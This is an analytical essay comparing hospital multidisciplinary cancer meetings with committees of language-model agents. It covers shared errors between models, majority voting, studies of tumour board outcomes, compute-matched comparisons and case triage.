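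*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures shared and random error separately in 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. When the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining correlation was close to zero, which means that a model's answers to a question shared one error and otherwise varied independently.

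Two answers from different models correlated at 0.591, which is lower than for two answers from the same model but still high. By the study's calculation, averaging 30 such answers reduces error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. The same formula gives 1.1 for 30 answers from a single model.

A faulty answer key could produce a similar pattern, because good models would all appear to make the same mistake. When the researchers removed the 5.5% of questions they had flagged as possibly having a wrong key, the average error changed very little. Still, estimating quantities is very different from choosing a cancer treatment, and the results may not hold for larger models.

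### What five votes are worth

A simple calculation shows how much shared error costs a committee. Suppose five members vote between two answers and each is right 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

Now suppose that on 60% of cases all five members adopt one member's answer. On those cases the committee is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.837, or 75.5%, so it loses more than half of the gain from voting.

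| Share of cases with one shared answer | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| 30% | 79.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 71.4% |
| All | 70.0% |

In this calculation, the share of cases in the left-hand column equals the correlation between any two members' errors. The estimation study's figures would therefore put five copies of one model at about 71% and five different models at about 76%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the study measured how far off numerical answers were, not whether they were right or wrong.

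The calculation assumes that the members vote without discussion, are equally good, and each have a 70% chance of being right on every case. The result changes little if the shared cases are harder. With 60% accuracy on those and 85% on the rest, each member still averages 70%, and the committee gets 74.9%. Allowing more than two answers would help the independent members, because their wrong votes could be split among several answers, letting the right one win with only two votes.

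The assumption of equal ability matters more. *Diversity Matters* (2026) uses a similar model in which every member except the best one sometimes copies the same answer. Suppose the fifth member is right 85% of the time, the other four are each right 70% of the time, and those four share an answer on 60% of cases. They always outvote the fifth on those cases, and the committee is right 77% of the time overall, compared with 85% for its best member. A plain vote can therefore dilute an expert's judgment without any discussion, as compromise did in Pappu and colleagues' moon teams.

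A bigger committee doesn't solve the problem. In the five-member calculation, adding more members could raise accuracy to 82% at most, because accuracy on the shared cases stays at 70%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models shared error more realistically by giving each case a hidden difficulty that affects all members to some degree. If a case misleads more than half of them, the majority will be wrong however large the committee is. For members who are right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 in how the cases affect them, the paper's formula gives a maximum accuracy of about 75%.

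### Mixing models from different developers

The largest measurement of shared mistakes is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. The two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The 60% here is not the 60% in the voting calculation. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, and some of those answers would match by chance.)

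Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might hope. Other things being equal, two models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, whoever made them. Faulty answer keys might explain part of that, since they account for a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes.

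These results are compatible with the larger drop in the estimation study, from 0.906 to 0.591, which came from replacing copies of one model with different models. Whether the different models also come from different companies seems to matter much less, and that study found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

More recent results show that voting may gain little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote included weaker models, and choosing the best model after seeing the scores slightly overstates its advantage. But the six-point gap is the kind of loss *Diversity Matters* predicts.

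Developers can do somewhat better by choosing models that differ in how they answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups chosen this way with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam. There they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. A blank earns no credit on an exam, but in a hospital, a committee that fails to agree can pass the case to a doctor, which is much better than agreeing on the wrong drug.

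The most relevant medical test is *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), which applies MAC, one of the designs in Zhu and colleagues' audit, to rare diseases and complex case reports. Teams of models from different companies did better overall than single-company teams on both sets of cases. The single-company teams stayed close to the diagnoses their underlying model already tended to give. This is good evidence for mixing models, at least for difficult diagnoses where one model may suggest a disease that another misses.

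### Do agents agree for worse reasons than doctors?

These studies suggest that hospital teams disagree with one another more than patients would expect, while agents built on one model may agree because they share its mistakes. The claim about agents is well supported for exam questions and numerical estimates. It is less clear whether doctors differ from agents in this respect, because the hospital studies mostly measure agreement, not shared error.

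Doctors also learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. The sarcoma boards agreed most about a tumour near the shoulder blade, for which 13 of 21 recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery. Roohani and colleagues attribute this agreement to a trial with excellent results. The trial gave the boards a good reason to agree, but they might have agreed just as readily if it had been misleading. Separate human committees can be unanimously wrong, as the eleven Dutch boards were when they misjudged the same lymph nodes.

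The sarcoma boards' 9.5 out of 10 also weakens the contrast, because colleagues who share a hospital's routines may not be very independent of one another. But a patient can take the case to another hospital with different routines, whereas running a one-model committee again mostly repeats the first run.

Researchers could test the contrast on patients whose diagnosis or stage later became certain, such as people who went on to have surgery. They would give identical files to several hospital teams, to repeated runs of a one-model committee and to committees of mixed models. They would then apply Kim and colleagues' measure to whole committees, recording how often two committees give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If hospital teams did so as often as runs of the one-model committee, the contrast would fail. It would also be in doubt if unanimous agents were right as often as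 unanimous doctors. Researchers would have to exclude cases where the file itself was misleading, because everyone will get those wrong.

If the contrast holds, second opinions will be worth less as hospitals adopt similar software. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable situation in hiring, where each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would leave out 0.3%. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is unfair. But a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital has a similar problem if both hospitals use the same model, and needs to know which model each one used before treating their agreement as confirmation.

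## Whether a committee does better than one judge

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without a hospital meeting to find out whether it helps. Testing an AI committee similarly requires comparing its results with those of a single model.

### Breast cancer survival in Glasgow

*Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) has a comparison group from the same years, which is rare in this field. In October 1995, the Greater Glasgow health board set up multidisciplinary teams for breast cancer throughout its area. In the neighbouring health boards in the west of Scotland, surgeons went on deciding treatment by themselves until about 2000. Kesson and colleagues compared 13,722 women from the two areas.

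| Five-year breast cancer survival | Glasgow | Neighbouring areas |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis before October 1995 | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis from October 1995 to 2000 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Improvement | 7.9 points | 2.3 points |

The neighbours' 2.3-point improvement is a rough estimate of how much survival in Glasgow would have improved anyway, for example because of better drugs. Subtracting it from Glasgow's improvement leaves 5.6 points. After adjustment for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis, the death rate from breast cancer was 11% higher in Glasgow than in the neighbouring areas before the change and 18% lower after it.

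This is a large effect, but Glasgow changed much more than its meetings. Each new team had a specialist surgeon as its leader, who performed more than 50 breast cancer operations a year. Doctors who operated on only a few patients could no longer treat the disease. The teams followed written guidelines, audited their results and discussed them regularly with the director of public health. The guidelines came from the surgeon whose patients had survived longest before the reform. (He and the director of public health are also authors of the study.)

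The reform may have brought all patients' care up to the standard of Glasgow's best hospital. Before the reform, five-year survival in the city's hospitals ranged from 36.7% to 76.8%. Afterwards, the five hospitals that still treated breast cancer all had rates between 78.5% and 80.2%. Adding the neighbours' 2.3 points to the best hospital's earlier 76.8% gives 79.1%, almost exactly Glasgow's later average. Kesson and colleagues report that the hospital with the best survival already worked in a multidisciplinary way, which favours team meetings as the cause. But that hospital's results may have been due to its surgeons.

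Kesson and colleagues argue that specialist surgery can't explain all of the benefit, because earlier research had found only an 11–17% lower risk of death among women who had a specialist surgeon, and many Glasgow women already had one before 1995. That's reasonable, but the guidelines, the audits and the closure of small services are still possible causes. After the reform, the death rate from breast cancer was 28% lower in Glasgow among women aged 65 to 79, but it did not differ clearly between the areas among women under 65. Kesson and colleagues suggest that the guidelines, which set no age limits, gave doctors the confidence to treat older women more actively, but a surgeon working alone could follow the same guidelines.

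### Tumour boards in veterans' hospitals

Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) found very little benefit from tumour boards in the United States. They compared hospitals with and without boards among 138 Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres, using 27 measures of treatment, quality and survival for patients with colorectal, lung, prostate, breast or blood cancers. Seaman (2012) reported for Reuters Health, in *Tumor boards may add little to VA cancer care*, that only seven measures differed, and not always in the boards' favour.

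Some of those seven results may be due to chance. Even if boards made no difference, one or two of 27 measures would be likely to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Keating and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, and only one result passed the new threshold of about 0.2%.

Some of the differences are also hard to attribute to good teamwork. For one type of lymphoma, guidelines recommended a drug that boosts white blood cells during chemotherapy. At centres with a specialised blood cancer board, 39% of patients received it, compared with 61% at centres with a general board and 56% at centres with no board.

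Keating and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result: tumour boards may do nothing for patients, or their effect may depend on how the board works and who attends. The study could also have missed a real benefit because it compared whole centres. A board that discussed only some of a centre's patients could have helped them without much changing the centre's average. Follow-up was also short. According to ecancer's *Tumour boards linked to little association with effects on cancer care*, the patients were diagnosed between 2001 and 2004 and followed only through 2005.

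Some evidence suggests that the quality of the meeting matters. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* (Brülhart, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast cancer study in which survival improved only after the hospital reorganised its meetings. The hospital appointed a coordinator, had a pathologist attend routinely and discussed fewer cases, which raised the time for each patient from 5–10 minutes to 20–30 minutes.

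### Who gets a meeting

Brülhart and colleagues' review, published in November 2026, covers 45 studies of breast cancer meetings. Eleven looked at survival or recurrence, and ten of those found better results with meetings, but the studies are weaker evidence than that count suggests.

Five of the eleven studies compared patients whose treatment followed the meeting's recommendation with patients whose treatment didn't. We can learn almost nothing from this comparison about whether meetings help, because frail patients are more likely to stop or refuse a recommended treatment and also tend to die sooner. Patients who followed a single doctor's recommendations would probably also outlive those who didn't. The other six studies, including Kesson and colleagues', compared patients before and after a hospital introduced meetings, or patients with and without a meeting. The reviewers could not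 combine the results into one estimate because the studies differed so much. None of the 45 studies measured quality of life.

*Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients* (Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selection can distort a comparison between patients who were discussed at a team meeting and patients who weren't. The study covered 7,813 people with stomach cancer in Sweden, 68% of whom received a treatment recommendation from a team. Their median survival was 12.0 months, compared with 5.9 months for the rest.

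Patients without a meeting were older and less fit from the start, and doctors recommended only supportive care for 41% of them, compared with 17% of those who had one. Most patients without a meeting (85%) had also fallen ill before 2014, when some treatments were not yet an option. When Engborg and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, the apparent doubling of survival became an 11% lower death rate.

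The adjusted figure could still be too high or too low. Doctors notice more about a patient's frailty than a five-level fitness score can record, so some selection probably remains. But the analysis also adjusted for the recommended treatment, and recommending better treatment is the main way a meeting could help. If a team recommends surgery for a man whom one doctor would have offered only pain relief, the analysis doesn't count the benefit of the surgery as an effect of the meeting.

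Timing adds another bias. In the Swedish study, half the patients with a meeting waited at least 17 days for it after their diagnosis. A patient who died on day ten would usually have been in the group without a meeting, however good the local team was. Researchers call this immortal time bias, because nobody in the meeting group can have died before their meeting. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* describes the same problem in studies of cancer treatments, where patients who die before treatment begins count as untreated. When Engborg and colleagues removed the 292 patients who died within 17 days, the difference in death rates fell from 11% to 8%.

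The bias can be worse when researchers count meetings. *Multidisciplinary tumor boards and their analyses* criticises a study of 454 patients by Freytag and colleagues. In that study, only patients with more than three tumour board meetings lived significantly longer than those with none. A patient has to survive long enough to have a fourth meeting, so longer survival could explain the extra meetings. The patients with meetings did not respond better to treatment.

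A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but it is hard to run one in countries where the meetings are compulsory.

### Changed plans and corrected diagnoses

Researchers often count how many treatment plans a meeting changes. Brülhart and colleagues found eight studies that compared plans before and after a meeting, and in seven of them, 41% to 67% of plans changed. These figures show that meetings influence treatment, but not that the new plans were better.

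If the difficult lung cancer cases in Hoeijmakers and colleagues' study had gone from one Dutch board to another, the second board would have changed the type of treatment in about 43% of them. A third board would have changed many of the plans again, so the changes could not all have been improvements.

Researchers can check a change to a diagnosis more easily than a change to a treatment plan, because a tissue sample or the later course of the illness often shows whether the diagnosis was right. For 551 patients at an Amsterdam clinic for cancers of the digestive system, *Is there a Benefit of Multidisciplinary Cancer Team Meetings* (Basta, Baur and colleagues, 2016) compared the diagnosis on arrival, the team's diagnosis and the eventual findings.

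The teams changed the diagnosis or the stage of the disease for 121 patients, and were right about 120 of them. The one mistake was to change a correct diagnosis of oesophageal cancer to stomach cancer. Thirty-three patients who arrived with a diagnosis of cancer turned out to have a benign condition, so the correction may have spared them serious treatment. By these counts, about 72% of patients arrived with the right diagnosis and 93% had it after the team's review.

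This is much better evidence than a count of changed plans, but the study has no control group, so it can't show how much the discussion contributed. Before each meeting, a specialist radiologist reviewed the patient's scans again, and the clinic replaced any that were missing or out of date. A surgeon or gastroenterologist also examined new patients that morning. One good specialist with this new information might have made many of the same corrections alone.

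Patients were about 20% more likely to get a correct diagnosis at the first meeting if their treating doctor presented the case. The length of the meeting and the number of patients on the list made no clear difference. The result fits the idea that teams do better when somebody in the room has met the patient, but it doesn't show whether that doctor needed the rest of the team. Walsh and colleagues compared teams with individual doctors for lung disease and found no clear advantage for the team.

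### AI committees and real tumour boards

*Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several multi-agent systems on data from real cancer meetings. Systems in which agents with specialist roles talked to one another came closest to the human teams' decisions.

This is a point in favour of AI committees, and real cases are a harder test than exam questions. But matching a team is different from being right. Suppose a team chooses between two treatments and picks the better one for 80% of its patients. An AI committee that always picked the better treatment would match the team only 80% of the time, while one that made all the same choices, including the mistakes, would match it every time.

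*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, a benchmark of 611 cases from 219 tumour board meetings on YouTube. One discussion shows how a human meeting can catch an error. A board was considering more radiotherapy for a man with prostate cancer until the radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 gray. The doctor who had proposed it withdrew the idea, and the board decided to monitor the man's blood tests instead.

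In the benchmark's main task, a model receives a case summary and the slides from the meeting, and must write out a discussion among the specialists and reach a conclusion. Another language model then scores this conclusion against the real board's on a scale from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues tried 14 models on 184 cases. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 2.78, ahead of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

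The low score is not evidence against committees, because one model plays every board member and no member forms an opinion separately from the others. The benchmark also does not compare the simulated meeting with a direct answer from the same model. Models that wrote longer discussions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.63). Li and colleagues think this supports the value of sustained discussion, but the correlation is across different models, and the stronger ones may simply write more.

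It is also unclear how good a score of 2.78 is. Three doctors reviewed 15 cases and confirmed that the benchmark records the boards' conclusions accurately, but nobody checked whether those conclusions were best for the patients. There is no score for a second human board on the same cases, and given how often real boards disagree, a second board might well score far below 5. Li and colleagues have not yet compared the AI judge's scores with clinicians' scores.

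### One specialist's opinion and the joint report

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what a committee adds, because it scored an individual agent's opinion and the committee's final report on the same patients. Of 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the researchers used 110 to adjust an AI judge to doctors' ratings and tested eight models on the other 190.

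The procedure follows MedAgents, with one model playing up to five specialists, but the agents write full reports instead of choosing from a list of answers. After the voting, the model writes the final joint report with access to the case, the original opinions and all the reviews.

| Average score, from 0 to 3 | Main specialist's opinion | Joint report |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2.02 | 2.39 |
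| Choosing the most important problems | 2.31 | 2.83 |
| Coherent reasoning | 2.46 | 2.82 |
| Safety | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| Quality of the final conclusion | 1.27 | 1.38 |

The joint report scored higher on every quality in the table. The gain in factual accuracy is particularly useful, because the judge could give a zero for a single invented test result. Combining several opinions seems to help a model stick to the case and decide what matters most.

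The gain is much smaller, from 1.27 to 1.38, for the final conclusion, the only quality in the table that takes the correct diagnosis into account. The judge was also least accurate on this quality. When Bokov and colleagues compared its scores with doctors' ratings, its average error was 1.67 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Giving every report 1.5 would have produced a smaller error, since no score could then be off by more than 1.5. The gain is therefore very weak evidence that the committee reached better diagnoses.

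The models may also have seen the cases in training. The cases are public, and the specialist agents were given each article's title and identifying number, so a model could have recalled the published answer.

Reports that went through more rounds of voting and revision did not score higher. Those that every agent accepted in the first round averaged 2.53, while those that took three or more rounds averaged 2.44. This doesn't prove that extra rounds do harm, since agents may have argued longest over reports that were poor to begin with.

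### Giving one model the same computation

The comparison in *AI Consilium* is unequal because the main specialist wrote one opinion, while the full process, from choosing the specialists to the finished report, used an average of about 133,000 tokens per case in the same format. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of more attempts, more text and more revision.

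Most comparisons between a committee and a single answer don't account for the committee's extra calls to the model. A single model can also improve with more calls, without any discussion. It can answer repeatedly and take the most common answer, as in self-consistency, or write a draft, criticise it and revise it. If a committee makes 20 calls, a fair comparison gives the same model 20 calls to use one of these methods. Researchers call this a compute-matched comparison.

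It isn't obvious what to match in a comparison. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran the committee in *AI Consilium* without a fixed report format, it read about 55,000 tokens per case and wrote about 10,000. The reading adds up because each agent needs the case and later agents also need the earlier opinions. If researchers match only the amount of text the models write, the committee may still read far more than the system it is compared with, and cost more.

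Committees look less impressive in matched comparisons. According to Bokov and colleagues, work by Wunderlich and colleagues suggests that debate may have a much smaller advantage over self-consistency than over a single answer. Some advantage may remain, since Wunderlich and colleagues titled their paper *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. Bokov and colleagues also cite a large clinical benchmark in which agent systems were only moderately more accurate than single models but used more than ten times as many tokens. Zhu and colleagues' audit found uneven gains in accuracy.

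In a typical debate system, several agents answer a question and then discuss it before a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) tested voting and discussion separately and found that majority voting accounts for most of the gain that people had attributed to debate. In the paper's mathematical model, a round of debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Individual agents change their minds, but as many are likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one.

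This result applies best to committees like MedAgents, where all the agents use the same model and have the same facts. Discussion gives them little new information, so a developer could often save money by having them answer separately and counting the votes. The result applies less well when agents have different facts. In the HiddenBench tests, agents had to exchange their facts to find the right answer, and a vote without discussion would usually have failed.

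Voting is also difficult when the answer is a treatment plan. Five agents can vote between options A and C, but if they write five plans, these may all differ in the choice of drug, the dose and the timing of surgery. Somebody has to decide which differences matter and produce one coherent plan. *AI Consilium* suggests that models can do this quite well, but it doesn't show that they need a discussion to do it. The fairest test would be to have the same model write several complete reports without specialist roles and then combine them, using as many tokens as the committee.

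### A committee for brain tumours

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, made matched computation part of their design. TumorBoard is a committee of agents for patients with brain tumours and is unrelated to the OpenTumorBoard benchmark. Its specialists cover scans, tissue, genetics, guidelines and treatment. They have to submit each claim separately, with a link to its evidence, in a shared record called a ledger. A critic looks for contradictions and missing facts. A "safety governor" can then block a recommendation or refer it to a doctor, and the agent chairing the discussion can't overrule the governor.

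Liu and colleagues compared six versions on 360 cases. They report that all six used the same model, evidence and total number of tokens. The action score below runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system leaves out correct steps or recommends wrong ones.

| Version | Action score | Harmful recommendations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 0.612 | 14.2% | 0.18 |
| One agent that can look up evidence | 0.659 | 11.3% | 0.27 |
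| One agent that plans and criticises its plan | 0.694 | 9.1% | 0.43 |
| Several agents in free discussion | 0.708 | 8.7% | 0.72 |
| Several agents with the ledger | 0.741 | 6.8% | 0.78 |
| Full TumorBoard | 0.772 | 3.9% | 0.84 |

In the most informative comparison, the group in free discussion scored only 0.014 higher than the agent that criticised its own plan. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for this difference, and it is so small that it could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over a direct answer came from looking up evidence and checking the plan, which a single agent can do.

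The larger gains came with the ledger and the safety governor. Both are sensible, but neither obviously requires a committee. A single agent could also be required to link every claim to evidence, and separate software could check its recommendations before a doctor saw them. None of the six versions gave one agent the full set of these tools, so the study doesn't show whether they work better with several agents.

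The results also have two serious problems. The cost figures rise almost fivefold from the first version to the last, although the versions were supposed to have the same token budget. The text the agents read might explain part of the rise, because the researchers say elsewhere that they matched the text the agents generated and the number of searches. Even the self-critical agent cost about half as much as the full committee, so the budgets may not have been equal in any sense that matters to a hospital.

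The other problem affects the main result, because Liu and colleagues report two different scores for TumorBoard without its safety governor. The fifth version, described as TumorBoard with only the governor removed, scores 0.741. In a separate test of the system's parts, removing the governor gives 0.776, slightly above the full system's 0.772. The rate of harmful recommendations also differs between the two tests, at 6.8% and 11.7%. If the second test is right, the governor makes recommendations safer but does not improve the action score, and the reported gain of 0.031 disappears. The paper also doesn't name the model behind the agents, so its results are hard for anyone else to check.

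### When several agents are worth the cost

A committee has the best chance of beating one well-equipped judge when its members bring something the judge doesn't have. In the prostate cancer meeting, this was knowledge of an earlier radiation dose. Among AI agents, it could be a part of the record that the others can't see, or a different model's knowledge. The teams that combined models from different companies and did better on rare diseases had the second advantage. Five copies of one model with the same file have neither advantage, although they can still help by averaging out random mistakes or checking a draft against the case.

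How much a committee helps may depend on the model. In *AI Consilium*, GPT-5.6 Sol received the highest scores of the eight models. Its agents all accepted the first joint report in about 80% of cases, so there were usually no objections to resolve in later rounds. The first reports may already have been good, or copies of a strong model may readily approve one another's work. None of the tests in this section includes the models released in November 2026, and improvements in single models could make a committee's benefit smaller or harder to see on the same cases.

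A hospital with a limited budget may get more from spending on a better model than on a longer discussion. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.71 for its joint reports without a fixed format and used about 65,000 tokens per case. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B averaged 2.54 and used about 207,000, even though it was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. Tokens from different models differ in size and price, so the hospital would need to compare what each model would actually cost.

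## Hospital reforms and their AI versions

Hospitals have spent years trying to make team meetings shorter, better prepared and less dependent on whoever talks most. Developers have built similar reforms into AI committees, partly to avoid paying for a dozen agents on every case. A reform should carry over if the reason it works among doctors also applies to language models.

### Sorting cases before the meeting

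In 2020, NHS England let teams stop discussing routine patients but required them to keep those patients on the list. A patient can skip discussion only after a consultant or specialist nurse from the team has assessed the case, designated specialists have reported on the scans and tissue samples, and someone has checked that an agreed standard treatment fits. If there is any doubt or new information, the patient goes back for discussion. Each quarter, the team reviews a sample of cases to check whether it would now sort any of them differently and whether that might have changed the treatment.

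In a pilot at Barts Health in London, a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist, a nurse and the coordinator sorted breast cancer cases two days before the meeting. The average list fell from 89 patients to 57. Some patients came off the list only because their files were incomplete, so the drop overstates how many cases were routine.

Teams can also sort cases with fewer people. Al-Hammouri, Almeida-Magana and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of streamlining measures in selecting and prioritising complex cases*, describe two models. In one, the lead clinician and the coordinator sort all the cases. In the other, each referring doctor sorts their own patients and the lead checks the result. They also note that each profession has its own idea of what makes a case complex. A surgeon who sorts alone may therefore miss a difficulty that a nurse would have noticed.

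The most detailed evaluation is *Streamlining urology cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (Arang, Pratt and colleagues, 2026), in which a urology team in Kent compared weeks when a urologist, a nurse and the coordinator sorted the cases with weeks when nobody did.

| | 23 weeks without sorting | 27 weeks with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Average patients per meeting | 32 | 37 |
| Average length of meeting | 158 minutes | 135 minutes |
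| Average time per patient | 4.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The meetings clearly became shorter, although the researchers did not assign the weeks at random. The sorting session took three people an hour and a half, or 270 minutes of staff time. Shortening the meeting by 23 minutes saves more staff time than that if at least 12 people attend. The shorter meetings also covered more patients.

The reform was meant to help the difficult cases, but it is less clear that it did. In the weeks with detailed records, patients who needed full discussion got 4.5 minutes each, slightly less than the average for all patients, easy ones included, in the weeks without sorting. The team seems to have used the time it saved to finish earlier.

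The Kent results also show why somebody should check the sorting. The full meeting still reviewed each routine case, for 1.8 minutes on average, before anyone acted on the plan. It amended 94 of 266 such plans (35%), and a hospital that skipped this review would save more time but lose those amendments. Most changes were small, such as a different follow-up schedule, and none reversed the treatment. But the members knew that their colleagues had already judged these cases routine, and Arang et al. admit that this sometimes led to passive agreement early on.

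Most British teams have not got this far. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,455 staff in which only 46% of those who answered the question knew about the 2020 guidance. Of those who knew about it, 13% said their meetings had fully adopted it. Even so, staff suggested better case selection more often than any other improvement.

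### Who catches a hard case that looks easy?

MDAgents, one of the systems in Zhu and colleagues' audit, uses a language model to sort cases by difficulty. *Meissa* (2026) reproduces prompts of this kind. The model reads the question and any image, then labels the difficulty. A single agent answers "basic" questions. For intermediate questions, a recruiter agent selects specialists and decides how they will communicate, another agent summarises their discussion, and a decision-maker reviews everything and answers. The hardest questions go to several teams. *Adaptive Memory and Reflection Multi-Agent System for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar system with low, moderate and high labels, in which the hardest cases also go through drafting, criticism and revision.

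MDAgents copies the sorting but leaves out the list. In a hospital, the radiologist can object when a routine case comes up on Friday. In MDAgents, no specialist agent reviews the cases that the first model classifies as basic, which were about four in five in the audit. If the model misses something that makes a case hard, it will probably miss it again when it answers.

Hou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Collaborate*, train a model to judge its own certainty. The model answers a question about a medical image and adds the word "certain" or "uncertain". An answer marked certain is final, while one marked uncertain goes to a small group of specialist agents. During training, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer marked certain and a smaller reward, α, for a correct answer marked uncertain. It loses β points for a wrong answer marked certain and gets nothing for a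 wrong one marked uncertain.

If *p* is the chance that its answer is right, marking it certain earns *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, and marking it uncertain earns *p*α. The model does better to claim certainty when

*p* ≥ β / (1 − α + β)

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 67%, and raising the penalty β to 4 increases it to 89%. The developer can therefore set how cautious the model is, provided it has learned to estimate *p* well. Hou and colleagues report that selective consultation cut the number of tokens by 72%.

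A hospital would want to change two things about this reward. First, it treats all errors alike, so missing a cancer counts as no worse than misnaming a harmless cyst. Second, it depends only on whether the first model's own answer is right, not on whether the specialists improve it. The model therefore learns to consult the specialists when it is unsure, even if they are equally likely to be wrong.

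This matters because help often does less for the hardest cases than for slightly easier ones. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tested whether the difficulty of a maths problem predicts when a large model will solve it after a small one fails. Ranking problems by difficulty did no better than chance (0.522 against 0.5), because the large model also fails on many of the hardest. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), passing general knowledge questions from two small models to GPT-5.4 raised accuracy by 77 percentage points in the second-hardest group and by 47 in the hardest. In both studies the help came from a stronger model, and a committee made from copies of the first model has less to offer.

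Another approach uses disagreement to identify the hard cases. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called CAMP that does this. An agent playing the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge of a patient) reads a hospital record and a list of possible diagnoses. It makes a first judgement on each diagnosis, then picks three specialists to suit the patient. The specialists vote separately to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or abstain. If those who vote agree and outnumber those who abstain, the system accepts their verdict. If they conflict, the attending agent goes back to the record and weighs their arguments.

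A case that looks easy to one agent therefore gets three more readings before the system decides. That is closer to the Kent meeting than a single label is, but three agents built on one model can still agree on the same mistake. On 2,000 records, CAMP running on Llama-3.1-70B judged every listed diagnosis correctly for 67.1% of patients, compared with 44.3% for a single agent. Plain majority voting among agents with identical prompts reached 66.6%, so choosing specialists for each patient added only 0.5 percentage points. On a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, it added 4.6 points (63.2% against 58.6%).

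Some cases only become hard when a new result arrives. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes that hospital teams may call in another specialty halfway through a discussion because of an unexpected laboratory result. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning*, therefore choose specialists in two stages, first from the symptoms and early tests and again when scans or tissue results come in. The second stage is roughly equivalent to NHS England's rule about new information for hospital teams. Choosing specialists this way reduced the average number of specialist agents per case from 17 to three. On 200 real team-meeting cases, clinicians judged 91.5% of the system's diagnoses correct.

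Sorting cases into easy and hard can work for AI committees and saves a lot of computation, but the hospital version is safe because other people can overrule the sorter. A developer could check the sorting by sending a random tenth of the "easy" cases to the full committee. If 40 of 800 "easy" cases were really hard, the check would include about four of them. That is enough to reveal a problem, but the patients in the other 36 cases would still miss the full committee's review.

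A scale from Bokov and colleagues could help test the sorting itself. Each specialist considers a case from the standpoint of their own specialty and scores it from 0 (a joint consultation is hardly needed) to 3 (it is clearly needed). Researchers could ask several specialists to score the same cases, then count how many the software answered alone even though at least one specialist had given them a 3.

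### Checklists and structured presentation

Cancer teams can also make sure they have the right information before they start. Lamb and colleagues developed a checklist for this, MDT-QuIC. In *Improving decision making in multidisciplinary tumor boards* (2013), they introduced it with team training and written guidance and followed 1,421 patients. The share of cases in which the team reached a decision rose from about 82% to 93%.

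The three changes were introduced together, without a comparison team, so it is impossible to tell how much the checklist contributed. Reaching a decision is also a weak test of quality, since the London breast team described earlier reached a decision in 94% of cases where nobody in the room had seen the patient.

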